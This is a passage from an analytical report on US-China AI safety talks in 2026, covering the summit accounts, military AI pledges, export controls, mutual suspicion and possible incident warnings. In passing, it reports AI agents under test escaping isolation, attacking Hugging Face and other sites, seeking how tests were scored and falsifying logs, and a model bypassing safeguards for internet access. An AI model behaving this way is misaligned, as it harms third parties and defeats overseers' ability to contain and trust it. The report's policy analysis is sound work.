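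This arrangement fixed one of Geneva's problems, because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and were already used to bargaining with each other. But both are trade negotiators rather than AI specialists, which made another of Geneva's problems worse.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate accounts. The table compares these accounts. The American one is the White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) summarises in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese one comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

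| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange of views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is in what each side calls the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not in researchers' narrower sense, so the American term makes the talks sound more concerned with losing control of AI than they are.

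The accounts match closely on substance, so the dialogue and the channel are real commitments by both governments. Their omissions matter more than the small differences between them. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

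Neither president presented any of this as a step towards restraint. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Shenzhen and the promise on military AI

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents would advance the dialogue at their next summit, which took place in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xie Feng spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) summarises his remarks on trade, technology and cultural exchange but reports none on AI risk.

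On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they also held a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. The three presidents issued a declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. In four short points they promised to reform the United Nations, increase fuel supplies, protect the legal immunity of state officials and hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good.

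The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on military AI. Reuters quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways during the interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

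If the agreement covers every military decision, a drone could not choose a target by itself, but if it covers only major operations, a general could order an attack and leave every target in it to machines. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", the idea the presidents had endorsed in Lima, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved but not necessarily in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

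VOA, which the US government funds, reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Several news organisations reported the agreement, but they all relied on the same interview, so their reports don't confirm one another. Bessent was in Shenzhen and probably did not invent the conversation. Still, China has not committed itself in writing, and nobody who was absent can tell which of Bessent's versions of it Xi accepted.

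Trump's remarks leave it unclear how serious the agreement is. He told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people had to watch.

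### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had planned the second round of the dialogue for November, but there is no public evidence that it took place then. UDN wrote that they had formally confirmed 27 November as the date, but no other outlet appears to have reported this. UDN also wrote that the September agreement was for a meeting in the fourth quarter, whereas both governments had mentioned November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

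The Free Press Journal, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, wrote on 3 December that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Chinese government announced the September round within days, so its silence about the November round suggests that the round was postponed or reduced to contacts too minor to announce, although officials may have met privately.

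The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported on 2 December that Trump and Xi were due to meet there, for the fourth time in 2026. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reported that on 4 December Trump told reporters China would be represented but did not say by whom. The summit's main themes include new technologies but also deregulation. By 4 December, neither government had announced a meeting on AI risk there.

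### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Five explanations for the 2026 talks are plausible: a new kind of model, a series of accidents, America's lead, the trade truce and the work of experts. The order of events helps to tell them apart, because nothing that happened after May can explain why the presidents agreed to talk that month.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that became known in the spring of 2026, exposed serious security flaws in widely used software, and banks and other companies rushed to repair their systems. Lawder reports that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix such flaws, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. The official who negotiated with China about trade was therefore also responsible for protecting banks from the newest models. This probably explains why he wanted to discuss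 non-state actors, and may explain why the Treasury took charge of a subject that diplomats had handled under Biden.

Mythos also gave Washington a reason to care about AI safety in China. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that Chinese models would soon have comparable capabilities, and a criminal could use one of those against an American bank too. China's minister of state security was instead concerned about what Americans might do to China with Mythos. Both governments could therefore want to talk about the model, even though they feared different things.

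The summer's accidents happened after the agreement in May, but they may have shaped what followed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

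If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers days before anyone in Washington could explain it. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help in such cases because it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

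Neither Bessent nor the Chinese foreign ministry is known to have mentioned an incident channel in May, but by September both governments wanted one. The accidents are a likely reason for the change, though not the only possible one. Xiao of Tsinghua had already proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May.

Bessent gave a different explanation for the talks. In May he said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". He did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions.

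An American lead in AI may well be necessary for this administration to hold talks, but it cannot explain their timing. American models were also ahead throughout 2025, when the governments held no talks on AI risk, and in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed. Bessent also had a political reason for his statement, which reassured Americans who see any talks with China as weakness. His claim about Beijing's motives is harder to believe, because Chinese experts had been asking for talks for other reasons. If he is right about Washington's motives, though, the dialogue is at risk whenever Chinese companies seem about to catch up.

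The trade truce explains the timing much better. Trump and Xi agreed on it in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and Trump announced soon afterwards that he would visit China. That was months before Mythos appeared, so the presidents would have met in Beijing anyway. The truce then gave them a series of summits to prepare and their negotiators a reason to keep meeting. The first AI round took place during a trade round, and the same two men led both. But the truce alone did not put AI on the agenda, since the first seven rounds of trade consultations included no AI dialogue.

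Experts from both countries had meanwhile kept raising the subject. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official talks to resume. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. In May, Xiao proposed technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises, work on common terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Her proposals look much like the later official agenda. Officials agreed in September on a way to communicate about incidents, and in November Bessent said he expected technical exchanges on safety tests.

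This resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because an official worried about accidents could easily think of a hotline without reading Xiao. The experts probably contributed by having modest, detailed proposals ready when the leaders needed something to announce. They had been meeting for years while official talks stalled, so their meetings can't explain why the governments acted in 2026.

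The best explanation combines the truce, which made official talks possible, with Mythos, which gave Washington an urgent reason to include AI in them.

### Whose concern changed

The talks support the idea that governments coordinate more when they are worried. They give much less support to a campaign aimed at China, because the largest visible change in 2026 was in Washington. Chinese officials had described loss of control in a 2024 framework, and Chinese experts were asking for talks before Mythos appeared. The Trump administration held no talks on AI risk with China until a new model threatened American banks. That model's capabilities made the administration more concerned, and a public campaign seems to have contributed little.

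Singer gives more credit to changes in China. He thinks a serious conversation about extreme risks was impossible in 2024, when only the Americans wanted one. Since then the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. If Singer is right, Chinese awareness could keep the talks from failing as they did in Geneva, though it did not restart them. Too little has been published to test this. Nobody has disclosed whether He's team spent 20 September discussing dangerous models or asking for chips.

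The agreements are also the kind that two determined rivals might make. A warning channel protects both countries from a war neither wants, without slowing the race between them. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

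Chinese advisers who know about the danger are still unwilling to slow down AI development. Gao Wen warned in 2021 that self-improving machines could be catastrophic. But when asked about American calls for a slower pace at a forum in Hong Kong, shortly before The Free Press Journal's report, he and other senior figures rejected them. "Development is paramount," Gao said, although he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace. Both saw room for cooperation with the United States, and Gong called for mandatory incident reporting.

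The dialogue's dependence on trade will soon be tested. In September the presidents extended the trade truce by only two months, and it expires on 10 January 2027. Zhu Guangyao, a former Chinese vice finance minister who helped run earlier trade negotiations, predicts in UDN's *陸前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章* that talks in January will make progress. If the talks fail but officials keep meeting about AI, that would be better evidence than anything in 2026 that shared concern can sustain coordination without a trade deal.

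## Why safety proposals are read as moves in the rivalry

The fourth premise is that Washington and Beijing can reach an agreement despite their rivalry. Even if both governments feared AI equally, each would wonder why the other was proposing safeguards. Many people in Beijing believe American calls for caution serve to keep China behind, and many in Washington believe China takes an interest in safety to obtain chips, information about American models, or time to catch up.

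People who hold either suspicion tend to confuse a proposal's effects with the motives behind it. An American executive may sincerely fear a runaway AI and still propose a plan that would leave China permanently behind. A Chinese negotiator may want to prevent accidents and also want chips. A proposal may be sincere even if it benefits whoever makes it, though the other government may still have good reason to reject it.

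### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing for slower AI development. In his summary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments should work with industry to govern the pace, and the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world in the same essay where he wrote that pacing would require China's cooperation.

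On 30 November he went further and asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

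Amodei also backed three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### How Beijing replied

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan notes that the ministry was treating an executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

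The newspaper also interviewed Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Xiang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation eventually but restrictions on its chips and models now. Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao had set out a detailed agenda for safety talks in May, so even a Chinese supporter of cooperation saw a commercial interest behind the essay.

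One test of this suspicion is whether the American companies slow down themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted that none would, because they all want others to slow down while they keep going. He was at least partly wrong. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards to get internet access. Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

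The companies reported these delays themselves, and six weeks is a short time. Amodei calls the delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But China trails by six to eight months, so Anthropic loses ground mainly to OpenAI and Google. The delay is decent evidence that the executives believe their own warnings, but not that they would let China catch up.

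The Chinese critics have a strong case about the effects of safety proposals. Qian quotes Amodei's September essay as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to have room to slow down. If China accepted this plan, it would be agreeing to stay second.

The critics overreach when they accuse everyone of trying to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. Qi presents Johnson's position and Amodei's as two versions of one plan to contain China. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, no American policy could disprove the charge. An American offer to slow down without tighter chip controls would be a fairer test, but nobody in authority has made one.

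### Accepting the risk and refusing to slow down

Chinese experts responded to the second round of essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the panellists agreed the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he said self-improvement was no longer a theoretical possibility.

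Gao Wen and Gong Ke still rejected a slowdown. Gong objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict rules coexist with innovation. He sees AI as an engineered system, not an uncontrollable force of nature.

His comparison with aviation supports more restraint than he asked for. Regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground the whole fleet after a crash. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, two days before the Americans did. Aviation also became safer because investigators could learn from each crash, but nobody may be able to correct a permanent loss of control of AI. Gong's proposal for mandatory incident reporting likewise works only for failures that people notice and survive. It would still help with the many smaller failures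 that might come first.

The forum weakens the case for raising awareness. The panellists already accept the risk, so more information about it is unlikely to change their minds. They disagree with Amodei about whether engineers can manage it and about who should decide. China's leaders take a similar position. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", but his government has not proposed slowing down either.

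The panellists were speaking in public, however, months after their foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's first essay, so they could hardly have endorsed his second, whatever they thought of it. Gao's exception for systems that could rewrite their own goals also covers a danger similar to the one behind Amodei's proposed waiting period. A Chinese official might accept a rule about self-improving systems but reject the same rule as part of an American "slowdown".

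### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls give Chinese suspicion a firmer basis than essays do. American officials measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

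| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips, as well as advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed and added one for computing power per unit of chip area | Nvidia made the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory |
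| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 more companies | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Chinese officials urged companies not to buy it |
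| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved buyers, for a 25 percent cut | A House committee backed a bill to let Congress block such sales |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips in other countries' data centres that serve Chinese companies | The public can comment until 19 January 2027 |

The November rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent H100s in Malaysia when they could not import them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. Data centres linked into a single system count as one. Centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips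 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That is low for frontier AI. It is just over a third of the 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, released in December 2024, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts.

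The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions, and doesn't mention accidents or loss of control (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. Chinese officials are therefore largely right when they say the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI.

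The controls may also make the world safer, as their supporters can argue, because fewer chips in China mean fewer dangerous models and give American companies more time to be careful. But Beijing has no reason to be grateful for either benefit. The timing made matters worse, because the rule, which BIS credits partly to Bessent's Treasury, took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

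### Chips for safety

ABC News quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asking what cooperation on frontier AI safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. One answer is a trade in which the United States would ease some controls and China would commit to safety measures such as testing models before release. Neither government is known to have offered this.

Washington has already eased export controls in exchange for other things. Under the truce of October 2025, it suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended controls on rare earths. Washington has also let Nvidia sell chips to China for a share of the revenue. It could in principle offer similar relief in exchange for commitments on safety.

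China would also get something it needs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the shortage of computing power a real constraint on Chinese developers, despite their workarounds. Selling chips would be the clearest sign that American calls for caution are not just containment, and it would ease China's fear of being left behind, which makes restraint hard. Washington would keep some leverage, because companies need to replace and add chips every few years and the United States could stop supplying them if China broke its promises.

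Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a different argument for selling. He told lawmakers that restrictions give Chinese rivals such as Huawei a protected market, according to More in *'America must win AI race'*. He accepts that national security must set a limit, but he profits from wider sales.

The main objection to trading chips for safety promises is that the chips arrive at once, while a government may break its promise later without anyone noticing. The same chips can also train military systems. By Amodei's reasoning, a smaller American lead would leave American companies less room to slow down. And if Washington offers chips for safety measures that China has its own reasons to adopt, Beijing learns to hold back the next ones until it is offered something again.

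Relief from American chip controls may also matter less to Beijing than many people in Washington assume. Chinese officials want domestic chipmakers to succeed, which is one reason they discouraged purchases of the H20. In under two years, Washington has also forbidden the H20, allowed it, approved a much better chip and then restricted rented chips. A Chinese leader who accepted lasting safety rules in return for chips would have to expect another reversal.

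A smaller trade looks more workable. The November rule depends on licences, so Washington could approve computing power for particular Chinese companies that publish safety tests, and withdraw approval if they stop. That would change individual companies' behaviour, but it would not get the Chinese government to limit its AI industry.

### What Washington suspects

American suspicion can be tested in the same way. Americans are right that China wants chips, since its diplomats raised export controls at the first official talks on AI in 2024, but its concern about safety may still be real. If that concern were only a bargaining tactic, it should appear mainly in speeches to foreigners. Yet some of the strongest Chinese warnings about loss of control are in a framework written largely for domestic use.

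The suspicion about information has more support. Days before Amodei's September essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. The technique is common, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

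Copying a model isn't evidence of whether Chinese officials sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but it does make some forms of cooperation riskier. A good test of whether a model can break into a power company's network is also a good exercise for training a model to do it, so an American official who hands over such a test may be improving a rival's model. Copying also gives Washington a reason to talk, because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

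The idea that China wants to gain time is the weakest of the three. The talks have not slowed any American company, so they cannot have given Chinese companies time to catch up. They would if Washington held back its own companies during long negotiations.

Some Americans also see Chinese proposals on AI governance as a bid for influence. They can point to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi presented in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Society counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and describes the body as a programme for building infrastructure and skills in developing countries. This is an ordinary way to gain influence and has little to do with frontier safety.

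American fears are also partly independent of what China does. Qian describes a "but China" bundle, a set of popular reasons to believe China is about to win, regardless of how its models perform in tests. One is that Chinese researchers are returning home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. A third is that China has more data, but only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese.

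People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down. But nobody could say how large a lead would be enough, so Chinese officials have reason to expect the controls to continue indefinitely. As they work harder to escape the controls, Americans worry more about the lead.

### The Nvidia affair

Suspicion between the two countries also extends to the trade in AI chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted. In this climate, American officials may read a Chinese proposal to limit AI development as an attempt to slow the United States, and Chinese officials may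 read an American one as an extension of the export controls.

The spying allegation is unproven. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify it, Beijing denies it and American officials reportedly disagree about the evidence. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reports an FBI assessment that American intelligence does not show Alice Huang to be a Chinese officer or agent. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in clearing her, but it attributes the assessment to the FBI.

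There is better evidence of smuggling. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang* reports that on 1 December Huang acknowledged to lawmakers for the first time that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. He said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any. The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted parts of Huang's testimony, according to the lawmakers who questioned both men. A Reuters investigation found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving restricted Nvidia hardware, although these contracts do not prove that chips reached China.

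The affair has made it riskier for American politicians to favour chip sales or close contact with Chinese organisations. In China, by contrast, Global Times' *Jensen Huang rejects allegations in 12-hour hearing* (2026) quotes an expert who called the questioning a "political loyalty test" for a leading American executive.

An earlier spying scandal ended cooperation on safety between the two countries. From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material from theft. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme collapsed. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. Cooperation on nuclear security took years to recover, even though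 both governments wanted to keep bombs away from terrorists.

### Trump and the new Congress

Trump opposes slowing down. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". But he is less suspicious of China than many in Congress. He allowed sales of the H200, approved the dialogue and questioned the allegations against Alice Huang. He would probably be more willing than most American politicians to trade chips for concessions, though he has shown little interest in asking for restraint.

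Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Business Times expects this, along with growing public concern, to improve the chances of a safety law. But many Democrats are as wary of China as Republicans are. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who questioned both Nvidia executives, complained that the company had nobody really in charge of obeying export controls. The most likely result is stricter rules for American companies and tighter controls on China. This is roughly what Amodei recommends, and Beijing regards it as containment.

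Lawmakers are already negotiating to put the three export bills into a defence law that must pass before the end of 2026. Controls in a statute are harder for a president to trade away than controls in a Commerce Department rule. A treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, so Trump would probably prefer an agreement he could sign alone. The next president could cancel such an agreement.

An American safety law could still help. Beijing doubts that American companies will restrain themselves and that one president will keep another's promises. A law that applied to every American developer would address both doubts better than an essay or a summit, and China would not have to agree to anything first.

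### Taiwan and military AI

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells the island weapons. Taiwan's largest company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. A crisis over the island could therefore lead to war between the United States and China and cut off the chips both depend on.

China has twice suspended talks on shared dangers because of Taiwan. It broke off climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China could also suspend an AI incident channel during a Taiwan crisis, when a misunderstood cyberattack would be most dangerous.

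Both armed forces expect to use AI in such a war. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats, explicitly to offset China's larger numbers. Chinese military writers call the next form of combat "intelligentised warfare". Neither government will readily explain how its systems behave or fail, because the other could use that information to defeat them. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for military AI, but neither the United States nor China did.

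A general-purpose model makes the problem worse because an army and a bank can use the same system. A government that lets foreigners inspect its best civilian model may be showing them part of its arsenal. This is a reason to expect governments to agree on how people use AI, for example by keeping nuclear weapons under human control, before they agree on what companies may build.

### When rivals have agreed before

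Supporters of coordination reply that enemies have made agreements in worse conditions. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies for a war against American troops. He signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks later.

Some of these agreements concerned a danger that gave neither country an advantage. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the global campaign, which succeeded by 1980. Neither country lost anything when the other vaccinated people. Keeping AI models from terrorists is similar, as long as the measures don't reveal secrets about one country's models to the other's government.

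Others reduced accidents without limiting the competition. By the early 1970s, American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other so closely that some had collided. In 1972 the two navies agreed on signals and on rules for keeping their distance, but not on how many ships either could have. The AI incident channel belongs in this group.

Limits on the weapons themselves were harder to agree on. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders the year before, fallout had alarmed the public, and each country could detect the others' tests from a distance. They had also tested enough by then that they gave up relatively little by accepting the ban. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would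 accept only three.

China reacted to that treaty much as its officials reacted to Amodei. It called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, refused to sign, and exploded its first bomb 14 months later. It joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1992. In 1996 it signed a ban on all nuclear tests, two months after its 45th and last test, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

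The precedent suggests that China will accept a limit when the limit no longer keeps it behind. In nuclear testing that took 33 years.

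## What could be agreed, and how it could be checked

The fifth premise is that each government can check the other's conduct well enough for an agreement to hold. How good the checks have to be depends on what the agreement covers. If Beijing hides an accident, Washington loses some hours it could have used to protect itself, but if Beijing hides a training project, Washington could lose its lead. Beijing has the same worry about Washington. The table lists five forms of coordination, starting with the least demanding.

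| Form | What each side reveals | What cheating gains | How the other side could find out | Concern needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | That its AI has failed, and how | Less embarrassment; a flaw stays secret | Victims and security firms notice break-ins | Low |
| Similar safeguards, adopted separately | Its rules and how it applies them | Almost nothing, since nobody has promised anything | Reading the rules and testing released models | Enough for each to act alone |
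| Exchange of testing methods | Part of what it knows about dangerous abilities | Good methods in return for poor ones | Specialists judge what they receive | Moderate |
| Shared prohibitions | Little when it signs, much more if it has to prove compliance | The use of a forbidden weapon or method | Often only after the forbidden act | High, but only about that act |
| Binding limits on development | Where its chips are and what they compute | Possibly a decisive lead | Chip records, inspections, informers and spies | Very high in both capitals |

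### Warning each other of incidents

A government that uses the incident channel has to admit that an AI system in its country has gone wrong and share enough information for the other government to protect itself, but it does not give up any capability.

A government could cheat by keeping quiet about an accident, or by passing off a deliberate attack as one. Silence is easier to expose than a false excuse, because victims often notice break-ins themselves. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

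A channel also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. And a warning comes too late to prevent the accident it describes. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should therefore turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

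### An AI agent in a hospital

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on accidents that seriously harm people or the economy. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked it by mistake. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and enters a hospital's network in Chengdu. The governments have left something undecided at every step of such a case, or at least have not announced a decision.

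1. The hospital's technicians find an intruder, but can't tell a runaway agent from a criminal or an American spy. The company may notice first, if its logs are reliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide by falsifying theirs. Undecided: whether Beijing may use the channel to ask about a suspicious attack, or has to wait for a warning.
2. The company tells the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Undecided: who must report, to which office and how fast, and whether the duty extends to someone who merely runs a downloaded model.
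3. American officials decide whether this counts as an incident. Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent could be enough, in which case they would send a warning as soon as they learned of the break-in. By Chan's standard, they might wait until the hospital stopped working. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Bessent said in September that notices would cover incidents that threaten national security, and one hospital might never qualify. Undecided: the threshold.
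4. Someone in Washington contacts someone in Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't say who would staff the channel. CAISI understands the models but has no authority over them, and CnAISDA appears to have no dedicated staff. Xiao suggests starting with designated contact points in the relevant agencies. Undecided: who calls, and who answers at three in the morning.
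5. The American official explains what happened. The hospital needs to know which addresses the agent is using and how to block it. But an explanation of how it got in could also expose a flaw in software that American hospitals use. Undecided: what a warning must contain, and what the recipient may do with it.
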